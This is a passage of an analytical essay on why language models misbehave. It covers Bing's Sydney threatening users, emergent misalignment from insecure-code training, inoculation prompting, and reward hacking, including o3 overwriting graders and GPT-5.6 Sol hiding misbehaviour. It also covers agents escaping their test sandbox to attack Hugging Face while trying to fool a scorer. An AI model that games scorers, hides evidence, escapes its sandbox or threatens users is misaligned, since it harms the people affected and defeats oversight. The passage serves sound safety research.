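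Sydney's behaviour gives some support to Gwern. It repeated itself the way base models often do, which human raters usually mark down. It also argued with users, although training on human ratings tends to encourage agreement. Microsoft probably launched the model with less post-training than ChatGPT had received, and it is uncertain whether the model had received any RLHF.

### A wrong objective, but which one?

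If the objective is the text-prediction loss, the first root applies to Sydney as it does to every language model. Quarrels and threats are common in web text, and a perfect predictor would reproduce them in the right context. But ChatGPT was also trained to predict text, so the loss can't explain why the two chatbots behaved differently.

Explaining Sydney's behavior by a bad post-training reward requires that it was trained with RLHF, which is disputed. Without RLHF there was no learned reward to be wrong, and Hubinger's suggestions about different raters and over-training don't apply. A bad reward should affect ordinary answers as well as long arguments, because raters mostly see ordinary requests. It could explain Sydney's constant emoji and repetitive sentences. It is a poor explanation of the threats, since raters are unlikely to have preferred them and most users met a polite chatbot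 at first.

The prompt is the most interesting candidate. The rules told the chatbot to keep its code name secret, and in conversation it called its rules "confidential and permanent". A system that treated protecting those rules as its goal would have had reason to see von Hagen as a threat. If the chatbot did this, its hostility should centre on people who expose or question the rules. Several cases fit, including one where it called a user its enemy for pointing out that prompt injection worked on it.

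The rules in the prompt don't explain the quarrel about *Avatar*, where nobody had mentioned them, or the declaration of love. A sensible employee given those rules would have stayed courteous and kept the name private without threatening anyone. So the prompt may have supplied the subject of some of the quarrels without causing the hostility.

Microsoft could have tested this by running the same model without the secrecy rules, but no such experiment is public. The wording of the rules is also partly uncertain. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the leaked rules were genuine, but Parakhin said the real prompt would also have contained example conversations, and some users' versions described abilities that the chatbot couldn't have had.

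### Did the testers look for the wrong things?

Parakhin said that the team had focused on accuracy, security and the usual categories of responsible AI. Most people used the chatbot for only one to three turns, and the team was late to discover that it drifted in long conversations. He also admitted that, in the simulated attacks Bird described, the model playing the hostile user was less creative than real people and "very nice by default". A simulated user as polite as the chatbot is unlikely to start the kind of argument that makes the chatbot misbehave.

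The user ratings had a similar gap. A thumbs up from 71% of users mostly reflects typical searches, so it is weak evidence about rare conversations. If one conversation in a hundred becomes long enough to cause trouble, a million conversations include 10,000 of them, but these would barely change the average rating.

All this shows that Microsoft evaluated the chatbot badly, but the failure doesn't quite match the root that Amodei and colleagues called costly evaluation. Anyone could tell in a few seconds that the chatbot shouldn't threaten to ruin a philosopher, but it was hard to produce the conversation in which the threat appeared.

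If the training conversations had all been short and friendly, Sydney might have behaved just as badly after the launch even with careful judges scoring every reply, because they would have found nothing to correct. Longer and angrier conversations would have shown them bad replies to correct. The change that matters is therefore the range of situations in training, which belongs to faulty learning. Costly evaluation would explain failures that hurried judges miss, but Sydney's threats were not subtle.

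The November complaint weakens the case further, because Microsoft received it for free more than two months before the launch. Parakhin's claim of no negative feedback suggests that the complaint never reached the people who could have acted on it, which would be an organisational failure.

### Too little training, or the wrong conversations

One mechanism in Gwern's account would explain why Sydney got worse as conversations went on. A model trained on example dialogues learns from good replies that follow other good replies, so it doesn't learn what to do after a bad reply of its own. Once it makes a mistake in use, it is in a situation its training never covered, where another mistake is more likely. Researchers have long known about this problem in imitation learning. RLHF reduces it because the model generates its own replies during training, including bad ones, and gets a score for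 them.

A simple calculation shows how much the ability to recover matters. Let $p$ be the chance that a reply sends a good conversation off track, and $r$ the chance that the next reply brings a bad one back. After $n$ replies, the share of conversations that are off track is

$$\frac{p}{p+r}\left(1-(1-p-r)^n\right)$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $p$ is 1%.

| Replies | Off track if the model never recovers ($r = 0$) | Off track if it recovers half the time ($r = 0.5$) |
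|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 2% |
| 15 | 14% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 2% |

One model recovers after a mistake and the other doesn't, but both make the first mistake equally often and look much alike in short tests. Gwern thought ChatGPT behaved like the model that recovers and Sydney like the one that doesn't. If he was right, Microsoft's five-turn limit reduced the damage without improving Sydney.

If this explanation is right, the same prompt and the same users would have caused far less trouble with a more thoroughly trained version of the model. No one has published that comparison, but there is indirect evidence. Dave Willner, who led trust and safety at OpenAI, recalled that GPT-4 tended to be "a bit of a mirror" when it first emerged from training, and could encourage a user who was considering self-harm. OpenAI reduced some of these behaviours with the help of hundreds of human testers. The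 finished GPT-4, released in March 2023, did not become known for threatening its users. This counts against the simple form of Hubinger's scary hypothesis, since a large model evidently did not have to behave like Sydney.

Bing also went wrong in short conversations. One user reported that it gave a suspicious, defensive reply to a harmless question about pictures made of text characters after only about four interactions. When von Hagen asked about himself, Bing threatened him because of what its search found, which didn't require a long conversation. Microsoft's figure of 15 questions may be the point where trouble became common, but it doesn't account for every case.

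Sydney failed in two ways in the *Avatar* quarrel. It got the date wrong, which is a clear case of faulty learning, since a system with perfect beliefs would have known it was 2023 and had nothing to argue about. It also handled the disagreement badly. A courteous assistant with the same wrong date would have apologised or suggested checking a calendar. More accurate beliefs would have prevented this quarrel, but they would not have made the chatbot any better at handling the next one.

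### Did the conversation bring out a hostile character?

Some of the best evidence about Sydney's character comes from Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery. He tried to reproduce the hostile conversations by copying other people's prompts, but this never seemed to work. Then he asked the chatbot about von Hagen. It found the tweets about its rules, as it had for von Hagen himself, but this time it called him friendly and intelligent and said he had no malicious intent. It also said it would not retaliate even if he harmed it.

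The chatbot's manner changed as Thompson pushed it. He told it to pretend to be Sydney without any rules and describe its revenge, and it wrote several paragraphs, which then disappeared. He demanded them back, told it it wasn't allowed to disagree with him, and asked, "Why are you a bad assistant?" It replied that it was not one, and asked, "Why are you a bad researcher?" In a later session, it objected when he called it a girl. After he refused to apologise, it told him he was not a good person and that it would block him, report him and forget him.

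The reply about a bad researcher copies the form of Thompson's question almost word for word. Microsoft's explanation about tone and Parakhin's explanation about confusion between speakers both predict this. Neither explains why Sydney declared its love to Roose, who had not declared any for it, or why the chatbot sounded so similar in quarrels with different people. One experienced user said that its particular kind of hostility stayed the same from one person to the next, and that the same prompts caused nothing like it in ChatGPT or Claude.

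If the model infers a character from the text so far, its hostility should have a recognisable personality, appear when the text suggests such a speaker, and recede when the text suggests a different one. Stratechery describes Sydney's personality as that of someone "under-appreciated and over-achieving" who constantly feels disrespected. It also quotes a guess by Janus, whose simulator idea Shanahan and colleagues used, that models can settle into a number of such characters and that Sydney was one of them.

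Search results provide the most useful evidence here. When something in Thompson's conversation with Sydney triggered an ordinary search, the chatbot tended to go back to being Bing. He thought this was because it gave the most recent answer a lot of weight, which is close to what Lu and colleagues later measured in other models. For von Hagen, a search had the opposite effect because it brought up evidence that he had attacked the chatbot. If long conversations only confused the model, extra text should not have restored its good behaviour. If the chatbot was only protecting its rules, news of the leak should also have made it hostile to von Hagen when Thompson asked about him.

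The rules may have contributed in another way. A commentary in the AI Incident Database lists hidden instructions that the chatbot received before Roose typed anything, including that Sydney identifies as "Bing Search", "not an assistant". Microsoft presumably meant this as branding. But if post-training works by making one helpful character likely, telling the model that it isn't an assistant could make that character less likely. Thompson found that the chatbot rejected the word "assistant" when speaking as Bing. A secret name and confidential rules also suggest a character with something to hide.

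The same commentary compares Roose's conversation to improvised theatre, where actors accept whatever premise their partner offers and add to it. Roose suggested a shadow self, and the chatbot played one. The comparison fits the list of destructive fantasies well but fits the *Avatar* quarrel badly, because that user wanted cinema times and had not offered a dramatic premise.

Gwern suggested that the name may have mattered, because "Sydney" might call to mind a young, passive-aggressive character, but he gave more weight to the possibility that Microsoft had trained the model on old chatbot dialogues full of small talk and emoji. Thompson noticed that the chatbot claimed to be his friend and partner only when speaking as Sydney. But he had to work to bring Sydney out, so his conversations don't show whether the name had an effect separate from the coaxing and conflict that came with it.

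By the root test, much of the episode counts as persona selection failure. The chatbot moved between polite Bing and hostile Sydney while its weights stayed the same, and the polite version could answer the same questions without threatening anyone. Microsoft also referred to a designed tone, which shows that the company had a different character in mind. But the evidence is informal. Thompson spent about two hours trying to reach Sydney and found the experience gripping, and people shared screenshots because they were startling.

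The persona and training explanations are also compatible. If post-training had made the intended character only slightly more likely than others, a few hostile messages or one alarming search result could have been enough to make the model adopt a different one. Gwern's hypothesis combined the two explanations. He thought the lack of RLHF left the model able to imitate any speaker, and that dialogue data and search results determined which one it imitated.

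### Traces in later models

Sydney could read what people wrote about it. Gwern reported that by 16 February 2023, Bing was retrieving his comments and Janus's when users asked about Sydney. Conversations after that date are therefore less useful as evidence, because Sydney may have been acting out a published description of itself.

Gwern also predicted that Sydney would reappear in models trained on later copies of the web. In August 2024 a Twitter user showed that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open model, could write a rant about Roose as Sydney. This shows that Llama had learned about Sydney, much as it had learned about Hamlet, but not that the finished assistant would behave that way with an ordinary user.

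In February 2024, Microsoft Copilot, as Bing Chat was by then called, threatened users and encouraged suicide in response to certain prompts, and many people recognised Sydney's style. This is weaker evidence than it first appears that a new model learned the style from text about Sydney. Microsoft said that these users had deliberately tried to get around its safety filters. The original model also reportedly remained available through Copilot's Creative mode until August 2024, so some of the replies may have come from Sydney itself.

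People have reported similar behaviour in Claude 3 Opus, and Roose has written that several chatbots seemed to regard him as a threat. The reports about Roose have a simple explanation, since any model trained on the news will associate his name with an angry chatbot. Gwern expects the strongest traces in commercial models to be hard to bring out in normal use, which makes the idea difficult to disprove. Developers could test it as Tice and colleagues tested text about AI, by training two otherwise identical models, one with the coverage of Sydney and one without.

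### How much one case can settle

The best-supported account is that Microsoft released an early GPT-4 with too little post-training for the conversations people had with it, and that quarrels, search results and perhaps the secret rules then brought out a hostile character. I am more confident in the first half, which Microsoft's statement about GPT-4 and the reported warning support, than in any particular list of triggers. A few simpler explanations fail because text prediction alone can't explain why Sydney behaved differently from ChatGPT, Sydney could turn hostile without a long conversation, and the threats were too obvious for the expense of judging replies to have been the main obstacle.

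Only Microsoft and OpenAI could run the experiment needed to separate the effects of training and context. They would give the launch model and the finished GPT-4 the same angry conversations, then change the name, the secrecy rules and the search results one at a time. If the finished model stayed polite throughout, more training would have been enough, and the 2016 scheme would have led an engineer to the right fix. If removing a name or a search result made the launch model just as polite, the engineer would also have needed to know which character the text suggested.

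## Does the reward settle what a model learns?

Researchers have also run experiments on models they could train themselves, which gave them more control than the Sydney case allows. In the most informative experiments, they trained two models to produce the same outputs and varied only what those outputs implied about their writer. If the training target determined what a model learns, the two models should turn out alike.

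### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant replied with code that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for the hole, and the assistant didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad output. *Nature* published a later version of their study in 2026.

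The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but with the users in the training examples asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither kind became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that such a request explains the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

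Later tests have weakened the classroom result, which is solid for the GPT models on ordinary questions but doubtful for smaller models. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they wrapped each question in a note about preparing materials for a class, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classroom framing gave no protection. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after ordinary insecure-code training and 4.5–8.0% after the classroom version. As expected, the first training step pushed the model further towards misaligned answers when nobody had asked for the insecure code, but the difference was small.

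### How common the effect is

Insecure code is one of many kinds of training data that can cause broad misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

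Careless training seems to do more than wear away a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues tried it on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025) in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent.

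The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned in several fields. This result is important because the model receives only a number for each answer it writes. In supervised training, it might instead pick up hints of malice from thousands of words written by another model told to give bad answers. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that training draws on something already present in the model.

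The effect is also easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Training Wang and colleagues' insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns against reading too much into such recoveries. Its experiments also showed an almost immediate recovery at first, but largely because the training responses differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

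### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for what training had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, so its features reflect distinctions the model could draw in ordinary text.

They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after training on bad answers, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and tested which ones affected behaviour. They called the one with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character.

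When Wang and colleagues added this feature to the activations of the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. The change was sometimes visible in the reasoning models' written reasoning. For example, a version of o3-mini that they had rewarded for insecure code referred to a "bad boy" persona.

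Several of the ten features that most strongly affected misalignment concern sarcasm. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm in fiction, and models trained on it gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. So training on bad answers doesn't always give a model the same character.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature made models that had behaved well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

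Wang and colleagues' explanation is close to the persona selection model. They propose that training on wrong answers strengthens bad characters that a language model learned in pretraining, because those characters make the wrong answers more probable and so lower the loss. The model then takes on the characters' other traits too.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

If the breadth comes from what an example implies about the speaker, a developer could change that implication without changing the example. Two teams published this method in October 2025 as inoculation prompting. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then removes it after training.

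Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first showed the idea with two harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but often still used capitals.

They then tested three kinds of training data that had caused emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and examples in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the misalignment in each case. The models still wrote insecure code, hacked tests or expressed unpopular tastes after the researchers removed the sentence. A similar prompt that didn't mention bad behaviour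 didn't have this effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to keep a model from learning the narrow habit itself. They trained a small Qwen base model only on programs that passed a visible test by cheating. When the training prompts asked for code that works on the provided test and fails on everything else, the trained model cheated less and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four prompts, it did better than it had before any training. Prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better at preventing it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where prompts could bring it out at all. Small changes in wording mattered, though. In a test of sycophancy, changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

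The two sets of results are consistent if a prompt mainly protects against the trait it describes. That would explain why Tan and colleagues' prompt, which described malice, removed the malice but not the insecure code, and why cheating decreased when Wichers and colleagues used a prompt that described it.

The persona account explains this with the same arithmetic as a hostile conversation. When a model trains on a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the odds of a malicious character $M$ against the Assistant $A$ change by the factor

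$$\frac{P(y \mid x, M)}{P(y \mid x, A)}$$

Suppose a malicious programmer would slip a security hole into ordinary work half the time and the Assistant would do so one time in a hundred. An unrequested hole then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If the user asks for a hole, both characters would write it nearly every time, so the factor is close to 1. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula is a guide only to the direction of the change, not its size. Taken literally, it predicts far too large a change. Even a factor of 1.01, repeated over 6,000 examples, would multiply the odds by nearly $10^{26}$, yet the misaligned GPT-4o still answered most questions normally.

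Tan and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism, which works with or without characters. Training changes a model most where an example surprises it. If the model gives a response the probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of that response is

$$-(1 - p)$$

When the response has probability $p = 0.01$, the push towards it is 0.99, and at $p = 0.9$ the push is 0.1. An inoculation prompt requests the bad behaviour, which raises $p$ before training starts and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general. Inoculation therefore supports the view that context affects what a model learns, but it doesn't by itself show that the model infers a character.

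### Misalignment that comes back with the right cue

Inoculation may leave the bad behaviour in the model and tie it to particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence, then tested it with various system prompts. Misaligned answers returned even when the prompt described an honest or truth-seeking assistant. The same prompts caused no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

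One of their prompts repeats, almost word for word, two of the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, and it brought out especially high rates of misalignment. Giving the same lines to models with different training is close to the comparison that the Grok case lacked. The lines were harmful in only one of the three models. This shows that the effect of such lines can depend on training, though it doesn't show what Grok's own training contained.

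Diluting the bad data had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% of them were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. That model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

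These models had learned a character that changes with context, or perhaps several characters. A developer who tested them only with ordinary questions would conclude that the problem was gone.

### When the reward itself invites cheating

In all these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples on purpose. Accidents are more likely to begin with an imperfect reward that a model learns to exploit. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, using the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and Anthropic removed it before grading. Learning to hack the reward made the models misaligned beyond the tasks where they had learned to cheat.

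Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation substantially reduced this misalignment. Inoculation here means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable on coding tasks. A hack then looks like permitted behaviour and implies less about the character of whoever wrote it. Dubiński and colleagues also report that some misalignment remained in particular contexts when Anthropic instead used ordinary feedback training after the hacking.

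Inoculation may fail in different contexts under reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong trivia answers that it had written itself. With the inoculation prompt present, 11.6% of its later answers to other questions were still misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's wrong answers.

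OpenAI found milder effects from reward hacking. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The test may explain part of the difference, since it counts only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. The toxic persona feature became more active in this model too. So a hacked reward can affect behaviour well beyond the hacked task, but the two companies' results don't support a general rule about how far the effects spread.

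### Goblins

A harmless habit of ChatGPT's spread beyond the setting where OpenAI had rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, and one of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

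OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a separate reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without those words. The reward applied only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit because its example dialogues included some of the model's own answers.

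By the root test, the reward was wrong, and OpenAI removed it. But nobody could have predicted from the reward that the habit would appear in conversations where the reward never applied. The case also fits what Tan and colleagues found about wording. The Nerdy prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which might have kept the playfulness within that personality, but it included no instruction to mention goblins.

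The Nerdy case is weaker evidence for the persona account, because OpenAI doesn't report whether the rest of the Nerdy character spread along with its vocabulary. A verbal habit could spread simply because every personality uses the same weights.

### What the reward leaves open

Call the insecure-code objective $J$. It scores what a model writes in reply to coding requests and nothing else. Let $\pi_1$ be a model that writes insecure code and otherwise treats people decently, and $\pi_2$ one that writes the same code and also praises dictators. Then

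$$J(\pi_1) = J(\pi_2)$$

Maximising $J$ gives no reason to prefer either model. Amodei and colleagues' test for a wrong objective still works for the insecure code, which a perfect learner would go on writing, but not for the praise of dictators, because a perfect learner could do equally well without it.

A defender of the 2016 scheme can classify the praise as distribution shift, since questions about dictators are unlike requests for code. This is accurate but, as with the blackmail tests, it doesn't predict what kind of error the model will make. The defender can also point out that the classroom experiment changed the objective. Supervised training scores a response given its prompt, so changing the prompts changes $J$. The formula does change, but the target responses in both versions are the same insecure code, and neither version includes anything about dictators.

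Removing the insecure code would have prevented the broad harm, which supports the first root. For GPT-4o, adding a classroom request to the prompts also prevented it, even with all the insecure code still in place. This points to persona selection failure. The harm began with a wrong target, and what that target implied about its writer affected how far the harm spread.

### Is the broad lesson simply easier to learn?

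Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, offer an explanation that doesn't rely on characters. They found that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise, but that becoming broadly misaligned is a more stable and efficient solution. Training settled on that solution unless they added a KL penalty for changing the model's answers in other fields, as they describe in their post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

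A commenter on the post suggests a reason. A personality applies to every input, while a conditional rule requires the model to learn a connection between input and output. Suppose training increases bad behaviour by $\delta$. The broad lesson is to add $\delta$ for every input, and the narrow lesson is to add $\delta \cdot m(x)$, where $m(x)$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. If every training example is medical, $m(x)$ is always 1, so the two lessons fit the data equally well and nothing in the data favours learning the extra condition.

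Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning rate schedule to see whether a model could learn only the narrow task. They found no strong case in which a model fitted that task equally well and stayed better aligned outside it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea that training installs an evil persona, reasoning that an evil character should be evil whatever the prompt. They measured how far 822 prompts from real conversations lay from the bad training data in the model's activations before training. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When a system prompt told models to be evil, their answers showed no consistent relationship with distance.

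The correlation is probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that gave the best result, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Two of their other findings are harder to dismiss. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same. And when they took the activation direction associated with misalignment in an insecure-code model and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%.

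This is good evidence against a single evil character that takes over the whole model. It is weaker evidence against a character that depends on context, which the fishing-trip results already suggest. But if any feature of the prompt can make a persona appear or disappear, the persona account risks fitting every result.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The easier-lesson account explains why a lesson spreads, but not which lesson the model learns. A model trained on insecure code could have become careless at everything or curt with everyone, and either change would also have been broad. Under the persona account, the model takes on traits that appeared together in its pretraining text.

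Both views may be right. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) argues that training uses an existing persona when that is the easiest way to reduce the loss. In its experiments on Qwen2.5 models, training a small number of added weights on insecure code moved a model towards the misaligned persona. Training all the weights on the same data moved the model away from that persona, apparently because training could build a separate mechanism for insecure code. These results come from one model family.

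Nadaf tried to separate the explanations by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields instead of one. If the model is inferring an author, bad work in four fields should be stronger evidence of a bad character. If the breadth is a by-product of training on each field, spreading the data should dilute it. The mixture moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the four parts did when combined without joint training. But a second version of the measure gave the opposite result, and the model's written answers were inconclusive.

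A better test would train models on the same insecure code under two framings, one implying a well-meaning author and the other a malicious one, written so that the code is equally probable under both before training. If inoculation works only by making the code less surprising, the two trained models should be equally misaligned on ordinary questions, but if the model learns about the author, their misalignment should differ.

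Another test would change which traits go together, as Tan and colleagues did on a small scale. They first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters with the prompt "You are Bob". The name worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention language. Another name, Alice, which they had linked to capital letters, worked less well.

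Researchers could apply the same method to pretraining. Suppose one model learns from text in which people who write insecure code are mostly cruel, and another from text in which they are mostly kind but hurried. Both then train on the same 6,000 insecure programs. If the persona account is right, the first model should become cruel and the second hasty. If both became equally cruel, the text about programmers would not be the source of the cruelty.

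## Has more reinforcement learning made the original roots fit again?

The insecure-code experiments changed models with a few thousand examples. Commercial developers use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, and they expanded post-training substantially in 2025. Doubts about the 2016 scheme rest partly on the idea that rewards explain only a small part of what a language model does. If rewards now explain most of it, engineers can again identify an objective, and the three roots should fit recent agents well.

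### Cheating on graded tasks

METR is a research organisation that measures how well AI agents carry out software and research tasks. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated in tests. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and interfered with the measurement of its running time. In another task, o3 replaced the code that judged its solutions with code that always gave a perfect score.

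An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of the organisation's collections of tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, including in every run of one task. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

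The prompt probably did not cause o3's cheating. When METR told o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, it still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR expects o3 could tell this was contrived.

o3 also didn't seem to misunderstand what people wanted. After it produced the plan for the graphics program, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so misunderstanding may explain part of the cheating. Misunderstanding more easily explains older cases, such as the program that collected points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race, since that program had no representation of what a race was.

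The remaining explanation is the training reward. o3 receives no reward for its scores in these tests, so METR treats its cheating as evidence of what it learned in earlier training, where cheating was presumably rewarded. This inference is plausible because the tests resemble the graded tasks that developers train on, but outsiders could not inspect the training to check it. People paid to take the same tests, with a bonus for good scores, almost never cheated in this way.

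If the scorer rewarded cheating, a perfect learner would cheat too, so the root is a wrong objective. Costly evaluation also fits, because telling a clever solution from a hack can take specialist knowledge and a careful reading of the code. METR suggests using a monitor to find hacks and then closing the loophole in the scorer. Punishing the model for each hack the monitor catches might only teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The 2016 scheme works well here because an engineer looking for either root would examine the scorer.

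### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

By June 2026, cheating was common enough to spoil METR's (2026) estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

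The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The prompts and task wording may also have affected how often the model cheated.

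In the notation used for the robot, the last row measures $J$, the score that the software awards, and the first row comes closer to measuring $U$, what the people who wrote the tasks wanted. The gap is far too large to be noise. Training a model on scores like these would reward it for a lot of work that nobody wanted.

METR also found signs that the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was somewhat reassured that this behaviour was so visible and that OpenAI was willing to share it. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

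### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but got around both restrictions.

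METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

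The agents were trying to pass the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool this check.

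OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. OpenAI notes that many agents already had the correct flag and kept going for days, even though this couldn't raise their scores.

OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to look up solutions, while METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. METR's account better explains why agents that already had their answers carried on. Its investigators used the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, but they had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

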